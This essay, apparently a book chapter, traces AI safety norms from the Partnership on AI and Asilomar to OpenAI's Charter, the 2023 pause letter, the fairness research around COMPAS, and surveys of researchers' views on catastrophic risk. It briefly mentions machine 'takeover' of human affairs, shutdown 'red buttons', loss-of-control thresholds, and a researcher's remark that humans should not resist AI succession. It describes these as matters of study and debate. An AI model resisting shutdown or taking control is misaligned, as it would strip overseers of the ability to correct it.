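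The founders promised to publish the Partnership's research on subjects such as ethics, privacy and reliability under an open licence. This kind of sharing does the least harm to a company's competitive position. Facebook loses nothing to Google by publishing a guide to the fair treatment of users, but it might lose a good deal by publishing the design of its next system or delaying that system.

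The Partnership had no announced power to inspect laboratories, delay products or punish members that ignored its tenets. A member could presumably be embarrassed into leaving, but it would remain free to build whatever it liked. The companies also said that, for the moment, they would not use the Partnership to lobby governments. This protected it from the suspicion that it was really a lobbying group, but it also meant that members would not use it to ask for rules that bound them all. Such rules would have been the obvious way to stop one member from gaining by cutting corners.

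Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reports that the founders also pledged several years of funding, of an undisclosed amount, to what was supposed to be a "fiercely independent" organisation. In 2017 six directors from non-profits joined the board, and the membership later passed 50 organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The new directors made the Partnership less dominated by companies, but they could not make a company such as Microsoft wait for a rival such as Amazon.

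All this is a modest achievement, but it should not be judged by the standards of a treaty. If researchers at rival companies know and trust one another, hostility may fall a little, and they have someone to call when something goes wrong. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* quotes Suleyman and Google's Greg Corrado calling the partnership "a huge step forward" that would help AI teams share best practices. There is no good way to measure whether the partnership made any team more careful.

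### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI tried to get rivals to agree on principles. In January 2017, two years after Puerto Rico, it invited researchers and others to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes most of the people who would have had to slow down for one another. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman came from DeepMind, and Altman, Sutskever and Amodei from OpenAI. LeCun, Bengio and Ng, all absent from Puerto Rico, spoke or sat on panels. Musk and Larry Page both attended.

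*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes how the institute developed its AI principles. Its staff read reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They combined overlapping opinions into a set of draft principles, then surveyed the people they had invited to the conference and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and proposed changes, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

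A 90% threshold lets a small minority block a proposal. The list of attendees has just under 160 names, so about sixteen objectors would have been enough, and drafters had good reason to remove anything definite. The threshold also applied to each principle separately. If every principle had received exactly 90%, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of the 23, and possibly nobody would have agreed with all of them.

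Two of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) directly concern rivalry. The fourth, on research culture, calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. The fifth, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The fifth principle reads almost like a response to the race model, in which both teams would gain if they could agree not to cut their safety below 1. But the participants did not specify the safety standards, and in 2017 the field had none whose violation could be detected. The principle also offers no help to a team whose rival has already started cutting corners, when help would be most useful. The fourth principle includes both cooperation and transparency, but the participants did not address the possibility that a team might have to choose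 between them.

The last principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and not for "one state or organization". If laboratories believed their rivals would follow it, they would be less afraid of coming second. Bengio made a similar argument about society when FLI interviewed him. He said fewer people would have reason to misuse AI in a more equal world, so sharing its benefits was "very central to the safety question".

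FLI, whose sponsors included Musk and Tallinn, chose the participants, so they were not a representative sample of the field. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a ride from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. The blogger, who claimed never to have written a program more complex than one that displays a greeting, was presumably among those surveyed. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the meeting a "standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. A profession such as medicine can discipline its members because it keeps a register of them, but AI developers had no such register.

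Some people who signed had reservations. The nineteenth principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that as a scientist he agreed with it, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Like Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015, he signed without being much afraid of superintelligence.

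FLI then opened the list for signature, and its counter now shows 5,720 signatures. An older count on the same page gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among 3,542 signatories, about a third. This made the expectation more public than anything the Partnership had done. After Asilomar, a laboratory head who boasted of cutting corners to win would have contradicted a text that many of his peers, and quite possibly he himself, had endorsed.

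### Promises to stop

OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further than the Asilomar principles. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

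In the race model, this would turn two teams into one at the most dangerous moment, and a team with no competitor has no reason to give up any safety. It would also require a real sacrifice, which the Partnership's tenets do not. The conditions are hard to apply, however, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, and staff who think their own laboratory unusually responsible may never consider a rival safety-conscious enough. If rivals kept their progress secret, OpenAI would also struggle to tell when the conditions had been met. Cooperation here therefore depends on openness about capabilities, which can make the race worse.

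On 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, FLI published a letter that called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter has 31,810 signatories, more than five times as many as the Asilomar principles. It asked every laboratory to pause at once, so that no developer would have to pause alone and fall behind its rivals.

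None of the leading laboratories announced that it would comply. Musk signed, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

The terms of the pause help to explain the refusal. A laboratory whose best system was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up, so the pause would have held OpenAI back the most and reduced its lead. On the model's assumptions, a smaller lead leaves less room for safety once the race resumes. The signatories could reply that six months of safety work would be worth it, and that a leader with a long lead might never use it for safety. Both sides would have needed a way to check that the others had stopped. The 2017 principles did not provide one, and their call for trust was a poor substitute when each month might be worth a great deal of money.

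The refusal shows that the norm was too vague to settle the case in which people most wanted to apply it. The Asilomar participants had agreed to avoid cutting corners, but a company could sincerely believe that it was training a larger model without cutting any, so the refusal does not show that the norm had no force.

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI signed a deal with the Defense Department. Some users responded by boycotting ChatGPT and switching to Claude (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). Neither company had promised to refuse a contract for the other's sake, but the boycott suggests that some members of the public had expected that kind of solidarity.

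In April OpenAI published a new statement of principles. Desmarais reports that it contains no mention of stepping aside for a rival and takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer do so. That may be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and still included the promise, and leaving a promise out of a new document does not withdraw it. In the new statement, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The Charter would require OpenAI to stop even if nobody else did, whereas the new wording describes a joint effort, in which a company can wait indefinitely for its partners.

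Altman has returned to Musk's 2015 case for wide access. On his blog that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. By sharing, he seems to mean letting everybody use OpenAI's systems rather than showing how they work, since the new principles refer to giving everyone access to AI. Sutskever had drawn the same distinction in his email ten years earlier. Customers who can use a system but cannot examine how it works cannot easily tell whether its maker cut corners to be first.

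## Whose safety and whose benefit: the dispute over present harms

The participants at Asilomar agreed that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, and OpenAI's founders had promised something similar a year earlier. Both groups wrote as if people would gain or lose from AI together. Other researchers had noticed that AI systems already in use were hurting some people much more than others, and they wanted their colleagues to deal with this harm first.

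### Fairness at NIPS

These researchers began to organise three weeks before FLI's Puerto Rico conference. On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop at NIPS in Montreal called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML. Earlier that year, a White House review of big data had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. Hardt and Barocas asked how a program could stay accurate without discriminating, how to define fairness mathematically, and how people could test software already in use.

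The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in industry in 2011 to study such questions, described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. They could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. O'Neil also wondered how reliable the result was, since Google constantly changes its software and the same experiment might come out differently an hour later.

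Sorelle Friedler explained that deleting race from a program that sorts job applications does not remove its influence, because an applicant's postcode carries much of the same information. She and her colleagues suggested ranking people within their own group and letting the program see only the rank. O'Neil approved, pointing out that this was essentially affirmative action. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone, though the records could not show that the rule itself was fair.

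This work led to a norm that researchers should find out which people a system fails and let others check. The norm is easier to enforce than a general call for beneficial AI because colleagues can see whether a researcher has published error rates for different groups.

### The risk scores in Broward County

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article about COMPAS that became the field's most famous case. COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in many American courts saw such scores when deciding, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial.

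Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

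About 61% of the people with such scores were arrested again, with similar rates for black (63%) and white (59%) defendants. The program's mistakes differed much more by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had given a higher-risk score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white ones as low risk. After adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending, Larson and colleagues still found black defendants 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score.

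Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both races. It dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use" to people working in the courts. A judge looking at a defendant with a score of 8 wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. She cannot use an error rate for people who will not reoffend, because she doesn't know whether the defendant is one of them. ProPublica answered that the test looks different to defendants, since 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label.

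Both sides had their sums right. Let *p* be the share of a group who are arrested again, *v* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and *d* the share of reoffenders whom the program labels higher risk. Correct labels then make up *pd* of the group, and wrong ones *pd*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the wrong labels by the people who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

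For black defendants, *p* was 0.51, *v* 0.63 and *d* 0.72, which gives a false alarm rate of 44%. For white defendants, they were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.52, which gives 23%. These match ProPublica's rates apart from rounding. If Northpointe had made *v* and *d* equal for the two groups, the first term would still be 1.6 times as large for black defendants, and so would the false alarm rate. As long as the groups have different arrest rates and the program raises some false alarms, nobody can equalise all three measures. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case, therefore treats the instruction to "remove the bias" as a moral and political choice that engineers cannot make by calculation alone.

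*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had applied its two-year cutoff wrongly and so overstated the reoffending rate as 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error affects *p* and *v* but hardly changes the false alarm rates that made the story famous. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, they will make more arrests there for the same behaviour, and a program that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will reproduce the difference.

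### Crawford's objection

A month later, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, discussed ProPublica's findings in her New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She called the worry about superintelligence "hand-wringing" and a distraction from problems that AI was already causing. Besides the risk scores, her examples included Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas, and Nikon cameras that wrongly detected blinking in Asian people. She wrote that nobody knew why the risk scores were so skewed, because the formula was secret. The different arrest rates account for much of the skew in the errors, whatever the formula, but secrecy did stop a defendant from learning why he had scored a 7.

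On 7 July, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the first AI Now symposium at New York University, one of four White House workshops on AI that summer (NYU Law, *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*). A hundred experts met privately during the day to discuss inequality, labour, health care and ethics, and an evening session was open to the public (AI Now Institute, *2016 Symposium*). The organisers focused on effects expected within five to ten years. According to Boing Boing (2016), their report called for people displaced or marginalised by AI to help oversee it, and for changes to computer-crime and copyright law so that neither could stop independent auditors. Barocas helped write the report, so people from FAT/ML were now helping to advise the government.

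In October Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the case at more length in a *Nature* comment article, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They complained that hospitals and courts were using AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people.

The objection begins with the premise that attention is limited. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted "millions of dollars" and many conferences. A researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend it on another, but the same is less clearly true of money, because donors care about different problems. Musk, for example, seems unlikely to have spent his gift to FLI on auditing court software in Florida if he had not been worried about superintelligence.

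Her next premise was that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men". In her closing lines, which Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that an artificial apex predator might well be the biggest threat to them, while people who already faced bias were dealing with threats now. Bostrom's income and race don't affect whether his argument is sound, but people tend to notice the dangers they might meet themselves, and this can decide which questions researchers ask. Hewlett-Packard, for example, sold a webcam that had trouble recognising dark skin, a fault that a more varied group of testers would probably have found quickly.

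Crawford concluded that talk of superintelligence was drawing effort away from people whom AI was already harming. This assumes that some of the effort would go to those people if the talk stopped, and an observation by Crawford and Calo casts doubt on that. They note that even the many researchers who reject the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines far outstrip people, support putting relatively untested systems into hospitals and courts. Bostrom can hardly have distracted researchers who did not believe him. Commercial pressure and ordinary enthusiasm for new technology better explain their neglect of present harms.

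Crawford and Calo's more original criticism was of how companies and researchers dealt with the effects of AI systems. Companies typically released a system and fixed it after complaints. Crawford and Calo treated Google's proposed "red button" for stopping an AI system, the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, as an example of this approach. Other researchers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed that somebody would build the system whatever the users thought. Crawford and Calo wanted a "social-systems analysis" that covered a system's effects on everyone it touched, from conception to regulation, and could lead to the conclusion that nobody should build it. They gave the example of Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the list made those people more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. An analyst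 would ask where the police data came from, consult the neighbourhood, and ask whether the police used similar methods to predict which officers would misbehave.

### The replies

The 2015 research priorities covered law, jobs and ethics as well as superintelligence, so people who worried about the long term could fairly say they had not ignored the present. FLI's funding was less balanced, since it gave Bostrom's centre more than twenty times as much as it gave Vardi's meeting on the future of work.

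They could also reply that the two kinds of work share methods, and one of Crawford and Calo's own examples supports this. A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always put these patients straight into intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the program learned to classify them as low risk. Crawford and Calo would have an analyst look at the hospital's guidelines and the insurance rules behind the records. Amodei and colleagues would presumably have asked how a program could detect that its training data came from a hospital that was treating people differently. Both need a program whose reasoning people can inspect, and Foster Provost had discussed a tool for that at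 FAT/ML in 2014.

Another reply is that concern for one danger need not reduce concern for another. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, has also done research on reducing algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an article in Jacobin. But some advocates do rank the dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying, when asked about biometric surveillance, that once everyone is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter". Hinton told an interviewer that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone with these opinions can still support work on bias, but a funder who shared them would have a reason to fund other work instead.

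People in the long-term camp also disagreed about whose benefit mattered. Sutton, who had been a guest in San Juan, said in 2023 that AI might displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). People who fear extinction would object to that, as would those who fear a biased court.

### Was attention traded off?

Both communities were growing from almost nothing when Crawford was writing. The FAT/ML workshops led to a full conference in 2018, where Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented research (*Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) announced that the symposium's organisers would open a permanent institute that November, with "safety and critical infrastructure" among its four subjects. This growth counts against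 the simple story that concern about superintelligence deprived fairness research of support, but it doesn't show how much faster fairness research would have grown without the competition.

Later figures are more mixed. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (roughly 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics. Ethics research did not shrink, since the three conferences devoted to it accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025. Their share of all the papers rose from 2.0% in 2020 to 3.5% in 2022, then fell to 2.3% in 2025. The fall may have little to do with safety, because the machine learning conferences grew much larger over the same period, during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

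The most direct test is a set of survey experiments on the public, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is much weaker evidence about whether concern with catastrophe diverts professors' time and grant-makers' money from immediate harms, since that time and money are limited.

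### A car that misses some pedestrians

A self-driving car could plausibly be worse at detecting pedestrians with dark skin. In *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (The New York Times, 2018), Buolamwini recalled having to wear a white mask before face-detection software detected her, though detecting a face at a desk is a different task from detecting a person crossing a road.

If, to use invented numbers, the car misses one in 1,000 light-skinned pedestrians and one in 100 dark-skinned ones, and a tenth of pedestrians are dark-skinned, it detects 99.81% overall. Engineers can verify that it meets a specification of 99.8%, yet it is ten times as likely to miss a dark-skinned pedestrian as a light-skinned one. In the language of the 2015 research priorities, the company has built the system right but has not built the right system. The failure also fits the definition of an accident in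 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and if the training images came from somewhere with few dark-skinned people, it is a case of distributional shift.

A safety engineer could therefore claim the problem as hers, but she might never have found it. Because the average hides it, she would have had to think of comparing the groups, as people at FAT/ML were asking researchers to do. A fairness auditor can miss problems too, because he can compare only the groups he has thought of. Dietterich's work on "unknown unknowns" might also protect people the auditor hadn't considered, such as someone in a wheelchair or a carnival costume.

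Their remedies can conflict. If the law required only that the car detect both groups equally well, the manufacturer could comply by making it miss one in 100 pedestrians in each group, which would be fair but would increase the number of missed pedestrians about fivefold. A minimum standard for each group avoids this. Crawford and Calo would also ask questions that a better detector would not settle, such as how safe a car should be before a city allows it on the road, and why anyone is investing so heavily in autonomous cars rather than in public transport. Pedestrians bear the risk of the experiment without having been consulted.

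The car was chosen as an example because it shows the two communities needing each other, and not every case does. A program like COMPAS could meet its specification perfectly and still leave open which kind of error a just court should prefer. Conversely, a machine that endangered everyone equally would pass every comparison between groups.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, argued in a paper on reconciling the near-term and long-term factions that a more important division was between researchers who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. On this view, Crawford and Bostrom are on the same side, and both should try to change the norm that a researcher's work is neutral with respect to purpose. Baum added that it would often be wise to emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers were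 more interested in it. His proposal is sensible, but it doesn't help a funder choose between near-term and long-term work when there is only enough money for one.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the two Cambridge centres, made a related argument in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They called the divide a mistake and wanted more attention paid to the connections between the two sides, because how people handle today's systems will affect how they handle more powerful ones.

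In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to settle the dispute by counting a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on bias and privacy. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice these researchers use the term mainly for catastrophic risks. The definition matters because the name of a field affects who receives its grants and whom governments invite to speak. Researchers would still disagree about priorities, but they would do so within the same field.

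Groups may be able to cooperate on safety without agreeing on a definition. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to use together while understanding it differently. That looseness becomes a problem when somebody writes a law. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a 2024 California bill, later vetoed by the governor, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could meet one of these standards and fail the other. Wang quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked at the 2023 British AI safety summit whether it was not "existential" for a woman when her abusive partner threatened her with a faked explicit photograph.

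The communities remain largely separate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and institutes. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities, but both wrote a good deal about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Some of the difference reflects where they looked, since they assembled the two collections separately, and this makes the shared subjects the more interesting result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from these shared problems, and warn that people who merely attend the same meetings often talk past each other.

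Silva and Oduro are less hopeful. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their study, eight mentioned race and none named black communities. They had told their language models to give each paper one main subject and had defined discrimination as an ethics topic, so almost no safety paper could have had race as its main subject. But that does not explain why so few mentioned race at all. They also report that the safety frameworks of most leading AI developers set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. The exceptions include the chip maker NVIDIA, whose framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review.

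## How far researchers' attitudes changed, and why

Silva and Oduro counted a growing number of safety papers, but that growth does not show how worried researchers are about AI. To learn what researchers believe, somebody has to ask them privately and more than once.

### Polls taken before 2015

Researchers' concern about dangerous machines predates the warnings from Bostrom and Musk in 2014. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his short account. One question asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered it (Michie didn't report how many), about half thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

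Müller and Bostrom ran a poll between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. By high-level machine intelligence they meant a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. They asked people to assume it would exist some day and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) answered.

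| Group | Answered | Response rate | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 35% |
| Guests at two Oxford conferences on human-level AI | 72 | 65% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 21% |

Müller and Bostrom reported an overall probability of about one in three. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts. This group put the probability lower, at about one in five, and gave 8% to an existential catastrophe. These estimates still suggest that the profession did not think the subject was nonsense.

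People who thought Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire was nonsense may not have answered it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and told them that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". They followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether such people had stayed away.

### Two polls in 2016

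Etzioni asked the fellows of AAAI, who are among the society's most distinguished members, when they thought "superintelligence" would arrive. By his count, 80 of 193 (41%) answered. Of these, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose "never", and 7.5% expected it within 25 years. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the result under a headline to the effect that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

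Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was counted among the unworried. Bostrom also thought that superintelligence might well come later than most experts expected. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the highly cited authors in the earlier poll had given a probability of at least 15% to a bad outcome. They added that the answers to Etzioni's poll could also have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

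Still, Etzioni's figures help explain why so few researchers felt any urgency. More than nine in ten of his respondents thought superintelligence would take more than 25 years or never come.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 and apologised only for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. So in 2016 a distinguished member of the field was still willing to ridicule Bostrom, though not under their own name.

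Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the most informative poll of the period, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation to avoid drawing mainly people with strong opinions about AI risk. Respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who didn't respond.

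Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective, and asked several questions about it. Seventy per cent said he had identified at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, 63% said less valuable than other problems in the field, and about 8% said more. In a separate question, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. (A table in the same paper gives 47% and 11%.)

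Most respondents therefore thought Russell had a point but did not think the field should drop other work because of it. Bengio had held nearly the same position early in 2015. The median respondent also gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. People do not usually call a 5% chance of extinction a low priority, so either the respondents had not compared their two answers or they doubted that research begun in 2016 would help.

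### From 48% to 72%

Three years later, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers from the same two conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). This time, 68% wanted AI safety to be given higher priority.

The two surveys defined AI safety research differently. In 2016 it meant work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do, and the examples included long-term existential risk. In 2019 it meant making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Making a speech recogniser work in a noisy kitchen, for example, fits the 2019 definition because it improves robustness, but it did not count under the 2016 definition because it is mainly an improvement in capability.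 Almost any engineer favours robustness, so the twenty-point rise could reflect a change in opinion, the change in definition, or both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged.

A later series of surveys gives a better comparison. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that won one of FLI's small grants in 2015, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. Almost all of the questions in the 2023 round were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 of them, and that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research.

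| Asked in | Invited | Response rate | Wanted more safety research | Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 48% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 3,030 | 17% | 68% (broader definition) | 2060 (slightly easier test) |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

The rise from 48% to 72% is the best evidence that opinion among publishing researchers moved after 2016. But the response rate halved, which may exaggerate the worry if worried people are more likely to answer. If the percentages hold for everyone who answered, those who wanted more safety research made up about 10% of the people invited in 2016 and about 7% in 2024. Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. AI Impacts also believes that staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

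AI Impacts widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this probably matters little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences appeared to have very similar opinions to the full sample.

The 2024 respondents were also more worried about catastrophe than those of the year before. The median probability they gave for future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a few people gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

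They disagreed about what to do about it. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. More of them were seriously concerned about faked information (83%) and the manipulation of public opinion (77%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words, though a researcher may think extinction quite possible without it being her main concern.

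*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews such surveys, warns that wording matters a great deal in all of them. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2042, but put the automation of every *occupation* 56 years later, in 2098. AI Impacts cannot explain the gap.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports one newer poll, from October 2026, in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. The publication Cybernews ran the poll online with 103 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so the poll cannot show that opinion has moved since 2024.

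### What nobody measured

None of these pollsters asked the same population the same question before and after January 2015. Müller and Bostrom hoped somebody would repeat their exact questionnaire. Grace and colleagues borrowed from it but used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, asked a different group of people, and reported medians where Müller and Bostrom had reported averages.

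The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison begins in 2016, too late to show how attitudes changed from 2014. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back to the 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier replies (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The researchers believed this was the first such comparison in a survey about AI forecasts. The group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift could easily be random.

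So there is no way to tell how many researchers changed their minds because of the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter or Bostrom's book. The 2016 figure of 48% may have been 20% two years earlier, or it may already have been 48%. A claim that "the field woke up" in 2015, if it is about private opinion, has no earlier figure to compare with the one from 2016.

The later rise does not show that individuals changed their minds either, because it may have come mainly from new researchers joining the field. Even if all 1,634 researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted had still been publishing in 2024, they would have made up only about 8% of the people invited that year. If 48% of them still wanted more safety research and 74% of the newcomers did, the total would be 72% even if nobody had changed their mind.

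The pollsters also measured attitudes, not norms. To measure norms, they would have had to ask researchers what they thought their colleagues believed and expected, as Ferguson et al. did with social scientists.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues came closest to measuring norms in 2019, because some of their questions were about what *other* researchers should do. They found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. When asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to build such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to act, but disapproval of colleagues and a willingness to act on it are much of what makes a norm. Respondents also backed Google's withdrawal from Project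 Maven by 59% to 9%.

Support for openness depended on what was being shared. Among respondents, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, while 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Sutskever had privately drawn similar limits for OpenAI.

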